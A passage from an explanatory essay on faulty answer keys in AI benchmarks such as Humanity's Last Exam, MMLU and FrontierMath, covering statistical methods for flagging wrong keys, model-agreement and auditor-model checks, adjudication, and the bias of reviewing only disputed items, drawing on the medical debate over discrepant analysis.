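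Another possible explanation is that the new keys lean towards answers that models tend to give, because the experts could use the models' answers as evidence when they repaired an item. The audit also looked harder for faults where models and keys disagreed, which can favour the models. A new group of experts could test this by solving the changed items without seeing either set of keys or the models' answers.

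The corrections did not change the order of the seven models, except to separate two that had tied. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and Grok 4.1 last. But the gap between second-placed Claude Opus 4.6 and third-placed GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5.

Wrong keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because confident correct answers were marked wrong. Models taking HLE have to state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between this confidence and their accuracy. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections. The organisers had taken high calibration errors as a sign that models fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge. This may still be true, but wrong keys can also produce high calibration errors.

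### Scores and the error ceiling

When HLE appeared, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low partly by design, because both models had been used to screen the questions. They were above zero mainly because models do not always give the same answer twice, so a model could miss a question during screening and get it right later. The early scores therefore do not show how these models would have done on difficult academic questions chosen in another way.

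Later models scored much higher. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and the best score on the official leaderboard was 54.8% in September 2026. That score is well below the ceiling that any of the audits implies, so wrong keys do not yet keep better models from scoring higher.

False keys may still account for many of the leader's apparent mistakes. It scored 54.8%, so it missed 45.2% of the keys. If 15.4% of all the keys are false and the model matched none of them, they make up a third of its misses, and its accuracy on questions with correct keys is about 65%. If 26% are false and it matched none, they make up more than half of its misses, and that accuracy is about 74%. The 54.8% score therefore doesn't show that the best model fails nearly half of the questions with correct keys.

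### The 90% attributed to human experts

The organisers' paper reports no human score on HLE, either for the whole exam or for any subject, although press reports often say that human experts score about 90%. The paper's figure of over 90% is the accuracy of AI models on MMLU, an older and easier benchmark. The organisers describe a gap between current models and human experts, but they did not measure it by giving the exam to experts.

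The audits cannot fill this gap. Auditors fully solved a sample of the questions, which is close to taking the exam, but the published disagreement rate was measured after they had discussed the questions with the writers. The corresponding 84.6% agreement rate is therefore not a score that a person achieved alone. The organisers do not report how often the auditors' first answers matched the keys.

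A score of 90% would be suspiciously high. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, an expert who answered every question correctly would score 84.6%. To reach 90%, the expert would have to give the same wrong answer as the key on about a third of the questions with wrong keys.

A score of 54.8% shows that models have improved greatly since HLE's release, but without a measured human baseline, it doesn't show whether the best model scores above or below the experts.

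## Signs that the key is wrong and not the model

Strong models usually fail an item whose key is wrong, so a failure screen collects wrong keys, and auditors can use the same fact to find them. The widely used benchmark MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Checking all of them by hand would be prohibitively expensive, as *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) points out, but specialists could check a few hundred if they knew which ones to pick. The same paper cites a benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last place to second after a revision.

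Evaluators usually have the models' answers already, so looking for suspicious patterns in them costs little.

### Items that strong models miss and weak models pass

On a sound item, test-takers who do well on the rest of the test are more likely to get the point than those who do badly. If the opposite happens, the key may be wrong. Strong test-takers may be giving the correct answer and losing the point, while weak ones sometimes match the wrong key by guessing.

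Item response theory, a branch of test statistics, describes this with a curve for each item. The curve gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ matches the key:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Ability is measured in standard deviations from the average test-taker. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and the discrimination a is how sharply the curve changes there. The lower limit c is the chance that a very weak test-taker matches the key, which is about 25% for blind guessing on four options. The upper limit d is the same chance for an arbitrarily strong test-taker. On a sound item, d should be close to 100%, but a false key can push it below c, which makes the curve slope downwards.

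The table shows three invented four-option items, all with a = 2.

| Item | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, average difficulty (b = 0, d = 1) | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Sound, very hard (b = 3, d = 1) | 25% | 25% | 34% |
| False key (b = 0, d = 0) | 25% | 13% | 0.4% |

Most models miss both very hard items and items with a wrong key, so the share of models that fail an item is a poor way to tell the two apart. The strongest models' answers do distinguish them, because they match the key slightly more often than chance on very hard items but almost never on items with a wrong key.

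In May 2026, Land and Bikel applied this method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Four of the benchmarks are preference benchmarks, and the other three, including GPQA Diamond, are factual multiple-choice tests. They first estimated each model's ability from items that fit the general ranking of the models. Then they held those estimates fixed and fitted a separate curve to each item.

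Simply looking for items with a low upper limit did not work well enough. Nearly two thirds of the fitted items had an upper limit of almost exactly 1, which left no way to rank them. One item with a wrong key had a fitted upper limit of 0.73, high enough to look only mildly suspicious. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with d fixed at 0 and once with d fixed at 1, and compared the results:

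Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which measures how well a curve explains the models' answers. If Δℓ is positive, the answers fit better with the assumption that stronger models are less likely to match the key.

The method flagged the 874 items with positive Δℓ, about 5% of those fitted. To check these flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh several strong models' opinions of each key. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those GPT-5.4 considered subjective, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items is about 550, so the method found only a little more than half of the faulty items.

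Much simpler methods did almost as well for the highest-ranked items. One method correlates success on an item with accuracy on the rest of the test. The 100 items with the lowest correlations matched the 98% reliability of Land and Bikel's top 100, but reliability fell to 88% at 200 items. Counting how many of the ten best models rejected the key gave 91.5% at 200 items, but counting all models equally gave only 73.5%, because weak models miss so many sound items.

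The method needs many models with a wide range of ability, so old, weak models are useful. With half of the 114 models, 97% of the top 100 flags were still correct, compared with 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

These figures may be too high, because GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this does not rule out mistakes that many models share. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flags by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes judged a key correct when "subjective" would have been a better verdict.

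### Where the flagged errors came from

Many of the faulty labels came from mechanical rules. In one item, the reply marked as better gives advice on business etiquette in Japan and claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some items in RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, pair a short reply, marked as better, with a long, detailed one that contains a deliberate mistake. Strong models may still prefer the detailed reply, and it is debatable whether they are wrong to do so. Other errors came from older benchmarks, since benchmark makers often reuse questions without rechecking the answers. A third group of items had duplicate options or an answer that depended on convention.

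The share of flagged items ranged from under 1% in multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks to 32% in one category of RM-Bench. On GPQA Diamond, the method flagged 6 of the 165 questions that Land and Bikel used. They did not try to decide whether those six keys were wrong, because that takes expertise in the subject. They assumed that all GPQA keys were correct when they calculated precision.

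Stronger models can also do worse than weaker ones on a sound item if it has a tempting wrong answer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door from the other two. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. An item might change the puzzle so that the host opens one of the other two doors at random and it happens to be a losing one. Switching then wins only half the time, so the correct key is 1/2. A model with no knowledge of the puzzle might guess and sometimes choose 1/2, while a model trained on the original might miss the change and confidently answer 2/3. This pattern would make the item look mislabelled even though its key is right.

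Land and Bikel say that response data cannot distinguish such a case from a wrong key. They would review a flagged item, but would not change its key because of the flag alone.

### When every model gives the same other answer

Item analysis compares models that match the key with models that do not, so it cannot assess an item that every model misses. But if the models all pick the same option on such an item, the key may be wrong, because models that know the true answer will all pick it, while models that do not know it should often pick different options.

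In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested whether agreement among models can reveal wrong keys on 5,406 MMLU items. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they used four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all twelve agreed on an answer other than the key for 69 items. MMLU-Redux, the expert review in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already identified 34 of these errors. Yue and Vance judged another 29 keys to be wrong and left six cases unresolved.

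The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One of the remaining two items had no fully correct option. On the second, experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. Even if all six unresolved keys turned out to be correct, 91% of the flagged items would still have a wrong key.

One question is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the United States imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key is that both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right because GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, and the import adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

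Unanimous disagreement with the key is a reliable sign of an error here, but it misses most errors. The 5,406 items included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. An auditor who checked only unanimous disagreements would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

This test misses a wrong key if even one model disagrees with the others. If each model independently gave the true answer on 93% of the items with wrong keys, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them (0.93¹²). An auditor could find more wrong keys by flagging items on which at least ten of the twelve models agree, but this would also produce more false alarms.

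The 40% detection rate also gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. Yue and Vance found 29 among the items that MMLU-Redux had not covered. If unanimity caught 40% of the errors there too, those items contain about 72 wrong keys. Adding the 85 known errors gives about 157, or 2.9% of the 5,406 items.

### How much agreement proves

Suppose several models agree on an answer that is not the key. Either the key is wrong, or the models share a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the key is wrong:

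P(key wrong, given agreement) = er / (er + (1 − e)q).

As before, e is the share of wrong keys in the benchmark. The chance that the models converge on a single non-key answer is r if the key is wrong and q if it is right.

Suppose that 3% of the keys in a benchmark of 10,000 items are wrong, and that the models agree on an answer other than the key for half of those items. Their agreement then flags 150 wrong keys. If the models also share a mistake on 0.5% of the 9,700 items with correct keys, there are about 49 false alarms, and a flagged key has a 76% chance of being wrong. That chance drops to 7% if they share a mistake on 20% of the items with correct keys, because there are then 1,940 false alarms.

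Agreement multiplies the odds that the key is wrong by r/q, which is 100 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If 3% of keys are wrong and r is 50%, the key is more likely right than wrong once q, the rate of shared mistakes, exceeds about 1.5%.

Agreement is therefore strong evidence of a wrong key on easy items, where good models rarely make mistakes, but weak evidence on hard ones. When the key to a hard item is wrong, models are also less likely to know the true answer, so r is probably lower too. If r and q are both 20%, agreement is no evidence either way about the key.

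Hard benchmarks may also have more wrong keys, which partly makes up for this. If 15% of the keys are wrong, roughly the rate that Humanity's Last Exam reports, and the models share mistakes on 20% of the sound items, an r of 50% gives a 31% probability that the key is wrong. This is four times as high as in the example with 3% wrong keys, but the models are still mistaken in most disputes.

If models unanimously reject more than twice as many keys as are actually wrong, most of those rejections are false alarms. For example, if they reject 10% of a benchmark's keys, and reviewers have good reason to believe that only 3% are wrong, at most three in ten of the rejected keys can be wrong. Yue and Vance's twelve models unanimously rejected only 1.3% of the keys, so this check does not count against their result.

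### How often models share mistakes

If models made mistakes independently, they would almost never all choose the same wrong option. Suppose twelve models each miss 10% of a set of sound four-option items and choose at random among the three wrong options. The chance that all twelve pick the same wrong option on a given item is less than one in 10¹⁷. If the models always give the same answer as each other, the chance is 10%. Real models are somewhere in between, so an auditor needs to know how independent their errors are as well as how many models agree.

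*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured how often models agree when they miss the key on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the three models tested both missed the key, they picked the same option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when answers were shuffled between items. The 64–74% includes items with wrong keys, where two models can agree because both are right, so it overstates how often they share real mistakes.

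On 134 MMStar questions (8.9%), all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. The paper calls these questions only candidates for label errors, because the models' mistakes are correlated. It also notes that an earlier analysis with fresh human labels found a similar error rate in MMStar. This is weak support for the candidates, because the two analyses could have similar error rates but identify different questions.

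Models can share a mistake because they learned it from the same source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested this with official corrections to published texts, such as European Union regulations. The researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected versions and put them to five models, without giving them the documents. On three questions, all five gave the answer from the original version. In one of these, about plastics that come into contact with food, they answered that a certain test was not mandatory, although the correction had made it mandatory.

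On six other questions, all five models gave the corrected answer. Suppose a benchmark used these 59 questions. If its keys came from the corrected texts, the models would unanimously reject three true keys, so q would be about 5%. With keys from the faulty texts, they would unanimously reject six false ones, so r would be about 10%. Unanimous rejection would then only double the odds that a key is wrong. These counts are small, and the researchers chose topics on which a published source was wrong, so q should be much lower on ordinary questions.

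Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that answers each medical multiple-choice question eight times and looks for agreement. The table shows how often all eight first-round answers agreed, and how often the agreed answer differed from the key.

| Benchmark | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
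| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

MedXpertQA is by far the hardest of the four, so the trend is what we would expect from Bayes' rule. But all eight answers are samples from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on MedXpertQA is close to guessing. A model that has learned something false will often give the same false answer all eight times. The 79% therefore shows that a weak model's consistency proves little, but it is much weaker evidence about agreement between strong models from different developers.

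The 79% also includes answers that were right when the key was wrong, because any departure from the key is counted as a mistake. Such answers probably make up only a small part of the 79%. The model unanimously contradicted the key on about 23% of all MedXpertQA questions (79% of 29%). If 3% of the keys were wrong, they could account for at most 13% of those disagreements.

Wang and colleagues also tried to distinguish well-founded agreement from shared error. They had the system search for documents that contradicted its unanimous answer, then asked the model again eight times with those documents in view. Across three of the benchmarks, the majority abandoned 14.0–26.5% of the answers that were wrong according to the key, but only 3.3–5.5% of those that were right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA.

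For someone checking keys, this test is more useful when the model changes its answer than when it keeps it. With neutral instructions on MedQA, the documents led the model to change 12.0% of its wrong answers and 3.6% of its right ones. If the same rates applied to disputed items, the odds that the model's original answer was right would fall to less than a third of their earlier value when the model changed it. They would rise by only about 10% when the model kept it, because the model keeps most of its wrong answers too.

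### Using another model to audit the keys

Agreement can identify a suspicious item but does not show what is wrong with it. An auditor model can give reasons, such as a missing measurement or a changed guideline, for a specialist to check.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models from six providers on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. They then used such an auditor to check 612 of the questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve missed, and a random 60 that all twelve got right. They did not give the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, the models' answers or the group each question came from.

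The auditor had to choose its own answer before rating the key, but it could already see the key. Its answer was therefore not independent, since seeing the marked option may bias a model toward accepting it. Hiding the key until the auditor has answered would avoid this problem.

Whenever the auditor flagged a key, a second model reviewer was told to defend it. The flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

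| Group | Questions | First flags | Flags kept | Key plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 |
| All twelve models missed it | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 |
| All twelve models got it right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 612 | 136 | 125 | 22 |

The two models classified only 22 of the 125 keys as plainly wrong. They classified three as outdated, 37 as correct but no better than another option, and 63 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. All of these are key errors in the broad sense, but a model that contradicts an ambiguous key has not necessarily given a better answer.

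The auditor flagged nothing in the third group, which suggests that it does not find fault with everything. But with only 60 questions, up to about 5% of the keys in that group could be faulty even if the auditor never missed an error. The auditor may also miss the errors that all twelve models share with the key writer.

All twelve models missed 107 of the study's medical questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same non-key answer. The auditor and reviewer rejected the key for 59 of these 94 questions (63%), and in 45 of them the reviewer chose the same answer as the models. They considered at most 18 of the 94 keys plainly wrong. Agreement between models therefore pointed to a questionable item more often than not, but it was much weaker evidence for the models' answer than on MMLU, where that answer was right in 61 of 63 resolved cases.

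Many of the disputed questions come from PubMedQA, where a model reads the abstract of a medical study and answers a question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". One asks whether the Barthel index, a scale for everyday activities such as eating and dressing, is adequate on its own for measuring outcomes in stroke patients. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Other disputes are about whether a finding with reservations should count as "yes" or "maybe", which more medical knowledge would not necessarily settle.

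The three groups of selected questions leave out any question on which the four leading models agree on a non-key answer and a weaker model matches the key. These questions would be the most suspicious under item analysis.

Removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Much of this increase was automatic, because all twelve models had missed 65 of these questions. Removing those 65 alone would lift a score of 86.8% by 1.9 points.

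Removing the flagged questions did not change the order of the twelve models, except to break a tie. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had each matched 2,671 keys (86.83%). After the removal, Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%, because Flash had matched 19 of the flagged keys and Pro 28. Pro may have been better at working out what ambiguous questions meant, or it may have matched more bad keys. No clinician has yet ruled on the flagged questions, so the audit cannot show which.

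## How disputed answers are settled

Adjudication is a new review to decide whether the key or the other answer is right. It is necessary because when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the item is suspect, but either the models or the key could be wrong. The reviewers may uphold the key, replace it, accept a second answer or withdraw the question, though sometimes they cannot reach a verdict.

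### Expert judgement

The simplest method is to ask another expert, who will usually catch arithmetic errors, misread options and outdated facts. This works less well on narrow topics, where the second expert may know less than the person who wrote the answer key. Two experts who learned from the same textbook can also share its mistakes.

Reviewers who know which answer is the key may favour it because a specialist wrote it and other people approved it. Reading the model's explanation may sway them towards the model's answer, since a model can generate a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Suppose the key is wrong in 50 of 100 disputes and right in the other 50, and a reviewer can work out the answer to 30 in each group. Siding with the key on the remaining 40 would leave 20 wrong keys in place, while siding with the model would overturn 20 correct ones.

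Letting reviewers answer "undecided" avoids both mistakes but leaves items unresolved. Medical laboratories have the same difficulty when two tests disagree about a specimen. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that further testing of 62 such disagreements left 34 unresolved, five of them because too little of the specimen remained.

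Dropping the undecided items would probably inflate the model's score, because they tend to be hard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against discarding unclear test results and suggests calculating the figures twice, counting every unclear result first as positive and then as negative. On a benchmark of 1,000 items with 40 undecided disputes, an evaluator could likewise calculate the score twice, first assuming the key is right on all 40 and then assuming the model is, which gives a range four percentage points wide.

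A panel is more reliable than one reviewer if its members first work separately. Each member answers the question without seeing the key or the competing answer, then compares the two, unlabeled and in random order. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Members can discuss the item after recording their first votes.

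This calculation depends on the experts' errors being independent, but experts who have read the same books can all make the same mistake, as they did with the Kling and Horwitz chess position.

Doctors also use panels when no perfect test for a disease exists, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) lists panel diagnosis among the established methods. The FDA recommends that experts set the diagnostic standard independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects specimens. For a benchmark, this would mean agreeing on rules for rounding, units and acceptable sources before anyone reads a model's answers.

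A language model is a cheap substitute for the panel, but it may make the same mistakes as the models it judges. Microbiologists face a similar problem with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* examines studies that used PCR to settle disagreements between a PCR-based test and older methods. When only the new test had found a microbe, the second PCR generally confirmed the finding, as one would expect from two tests of the same kind. But when only the older methods had found one, the second PCR confirmed that finding more often than not, so settling a disagreement with a similar method does not always favour the similar test.

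### Evidence, calculation and proof

Published evidence can settle a question of fact and lets outsiders check the decision. A lack of published evidence is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because some keys, such as those that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam defended after the FutureHouse audit, may rest on unpublished experiments. Published texts also contain errors, as the official corrections to European Union regulations show, and several articles may agree only because the later ones copied the first.

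For a question with a numerical answer, a reviewer can repeat the calculation by another method or simulate the situation. For example, a model might answer 2/3 where the key says 1/2 on the version of the Monty Hall puzzle in which the host opens one of the other two doors at random. A program could play 300,000 games and discard the roughly 100,000 in which the host reveals the prize. Switching would win about half of the remaining 200,000, which would confirm the key.

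The simulation gives the right answer only if the reviewer has read the question correctly. A reviewer who doesn't notice the change in the puzzle will program the host to always avoid the prize, and the simulation will return 2/3. A second reviewer who misreads the question the same way will get the same result, so two calculations are independent only if two people have also interpreted the question independently.

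A formal proof removes most of the need to trust a reviewer. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. As Epoch AI points out, a proof that passes is trustworthy as long as the problem statement in Lean is correct. Translating a problem into Lean can introduce mistakes. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation can therefore change a problem about differences, and a valid proof of the changed problem will still pass.

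Formal proof can settle questions in mathematics and some questions about software, but it cannot show which compound a reaction produces. A chemist can find that out by running the reaction and analysing the product. Experimental evidence can outweigh the judgement of a whole panel and the literature behind it, but an experiment costs far more than a review, and its result may depend on temperature, purity or other conditions that the question doesn't specify. In medicine, even the reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has a condition, depends partly on agreement among people. According to the FDA, opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine which method counts as that standard.

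None of these methods can establish what an ambiguous question means. If the wording supports two answers, proving one correct does not rule out the other, so the reviewers have to accept both or rewrite the question.

### When reviewers cannot follow the model

Reviewing a model's reasoning can take longer than reviewing a person's, and reviewers may not understand it at all. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by four AI systems. Peer review of a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

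Disputes are easier to settle on benchmarks with short answers, because reviewers can often check an answer without relying on the model's explanation. They can multiply two proposed factors, substitute a proposed solution into the equation, or estimate an integral numerically.

If no such check exists, the reviewers can ask for the argument in smaller steps or for a formal proof. If that fails too, they should record the dispute as "undecided". Keeping the key because nobody understands the objection would penalise the model where it may know more than the reviewers. The reviewers also shouldn't accept the model's answer because its answers usually turn out to be right, since the review would then no longer test the model.

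### Three repaired benchmarks

MMLU-Redux (2024), an early benchmark correction, covered 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Its reviewers recorded the fault in each flawed question, such as a false key, several correct answers or unclear wording. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors, but found them in 57% of the virology questions they checked. They selected questions without regard to how models had answered them, so they could also find errors that models shared with the key writers.

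Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used models' answers instead to find the questions that needed checking. They wanted to know whether models' last few mistakes on old, easy benchmarks were due only to faulty questions, as many people assumed. They gave several leading models the questions from fifteen benchmarks, using random subsets of the larger ones, and inspected every item on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be attainable.

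Most of the faults were in the questions, not the keys. Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the researchers removed 310 of 3,062 questions and relabelled only 26. One reading question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowdworker made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question, to test whether models would decline to answer. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, 27 of the 300 sampled items (9%) were faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5%.

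The table shows the average number of mistakes per model before and after the repair.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of mistakes due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP: short arithmetic problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
| SQuAD2.0: reading | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd: what a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

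Faulty items caused more than half of the apparent mistakes on eight of the fourteen text benchmarks. But some failures were real, and most models still missed questions that are easy for people. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" refers to the pen, not the coffee. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones, but they show why an evaluator should not attribute every remaining mismatch to the key.

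FrontierMath was much harder to review. Expert mathematicians wrote its several hundred problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but it held back the corrected scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly.

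Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports the outcome, released on June 12:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest problems | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The update therefore dealt with errors in 147 of 350 problems, or 42%, more than the third that the first review had flagged. The human reviewers may have found errors that the AI-assisted review missed, or they may have fixed less serious faults as well. They removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of 128 in the easier tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to fix.

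If all 147 errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the error ceiling of the old version would have been 58%. The real ceiling was probably higher, because a correction can also clarify a question whose key was already right. To compare the two versions, an evaluator can automatically rescore models' existing answers where only the key changed, but the models have to answer again where the question changed.

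### What happens when reviewers check only disputes

Reviewing only the disputed items saves a lot of work but biases the score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the keys for 50 of them are wrong. A model correctly answers 900 of the 950 items with correct keys. On the other 50, it gives the correct answer 35 times and the same wrong answer as the key 15 times. Reviewers who make no mistakes then examine every item on which the model and the key disagree.

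| Items | Number | Points with the original key | Points after review of disputes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key, model right | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Sound key, model wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False key, model right | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| False key, model matches it | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 950 | 935 |

The model's original score is 91.5%, its score after review is 95.0%, and its real accuracy is 93.5%. The reviewers made no mistakes, but they saw only the 85 items where the model's answer differed from the key, so they did not see the 15 items where the model had matched a false key. This kind of review can raise a model's score but never lower it.

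In this example the review still brings the score closer to the truth, from 2 points too low to 1.5 points too high. With a different model, it could move the score further away. If the model had matched 30 of the false keys and given the true answer to 20, its real accuracy would be 92.0%, but the review would raise its score from 93.0% to 95.0%. The reviewed score is closer to the truth than the original only if the model corrects more than twice as many false keys as it matches.

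The review can also favour one model over another. Suppose a second model is exactly as accurate as the first, but the 15 false keys it matches are among the 35 that the review corrected. It loses credit on those 15 items and gains it on the other 20. On the 15 false keys that the review missed, it gives the true answers but gets no credit. Its new score is 92.0%, three percentage points below the first model's. Reviewing every item that either model disputes would remove this unfairness, because the review would then cover all 50 false keys.

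Collecting disputes from many models helps for the same reason, but it cannot reveal an error that every model shares with the key. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count of faulty items a lower bound. They checked every failure they report, but an answer marked correct could still match a faulty key.

A stricter rule for selecting disputes misses more errors. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and reviewed a question's answer key only if at most one model had matched it. They corrected two wrong keys, both in the same 25-question exam, so a model that had given both true answers gained 8 points on that exam. The review would have missed any wrong key that two or more models had matched.

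Disputes give reliable evidence about whether the model or the key is more accurate, because the two are both right or both wrong on every item where they agree. In the example, the key is right in 50 disputes and the model in 35, so the key is more accurate by 15 items, or 1.5 points. If competent, blind reviewers sided with the model in more disputes than with the key, the model would have outperformed the human answer key, even though its original score could never reflect this. Nobody can know how accurate either one is without checking the items on which they agree.

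### The argument over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued about the same bias in the 1990s, when new DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia appeared. The usual reference was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the microbe from a specimen. Culture missed some infections, so a positive result from the new test could be right even when the culture was negative. Further tests on every patient were expensive, and most investigators used them only where the two results differed, a method called discrepant analysis.

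Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that discrepant analysis makes a new test look better than it is, even if a perfect test settles the disagreements. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) also found that the bias usually favours the new test and that its size depends on how accurate the tests are.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, replied that discrepant analysis introduces only a small bias in specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears, and that this bias is generally less than that from relying on culture alone. Hadgu (1999) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* and repeated the criticism a year later in an editorial, *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*.

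*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows why no general rule can say whether the original or the revised figure is closer to the truth. It depends on where the reference makes its mistakes. In the benchmark example, the review improved the estimate for the first model but would have worsened it for a model that matched more of the wrong answers in the key.

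The FDA sided with the critics and advises against using results revised by discrepant analysis, because the method assumes without evidence that two tests are right whenever they agree. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. In a review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise found that experts typically do not recommend the method.

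Some laboratories still revise their figures this way. In the meningitis study, the new test's agreement with positive reference results rose to 95.3% after the laboratories retested only the disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more careful procedure. An independent laboratory retested the disagreements without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported its findings separately without changing the main figures.

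### Checking a sample of undisputed items

The remedy is to review some of the undisputed items too. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 invented specimens, sorted into four groups by their results on a new test and an imperfect reference: both positive, both negative, only the new test positive, and only the reference positive. They then apply a perfect test to 200 specimens from each group and weight the results by group size.

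The new test finds 90% of the sick patients when measured against the imperfect reference. The estimate from the four samples is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Settling every disagreement and trusting every agreement would give 98.6% with the same numbers. The sampling plan needs 800 perfect tests, while testing whole specimens chosen at random would need 1,450 for the same precision.

In the benchmark example, the model and the key agree on 915 items, and 15 of those keys are false. Suppose the reviewers check 285 of the 1,000 items, made up of all 85 disputed ones and a random 200 of the undisputed ones. They find 3 false keys among the 200, which suggests about 14 among all 915. Subtracting 14 from the 950 points leaves 936, an estimated accuracy of 93.6%, give or take roughly 1.4 percentage points.

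If the reviewers checked only 50 undisputed items, they would find no false key about 43% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the reviewed score of 95.0% needed no correction. With 200 items, the chance of finding none falls to between 2% and 3%.

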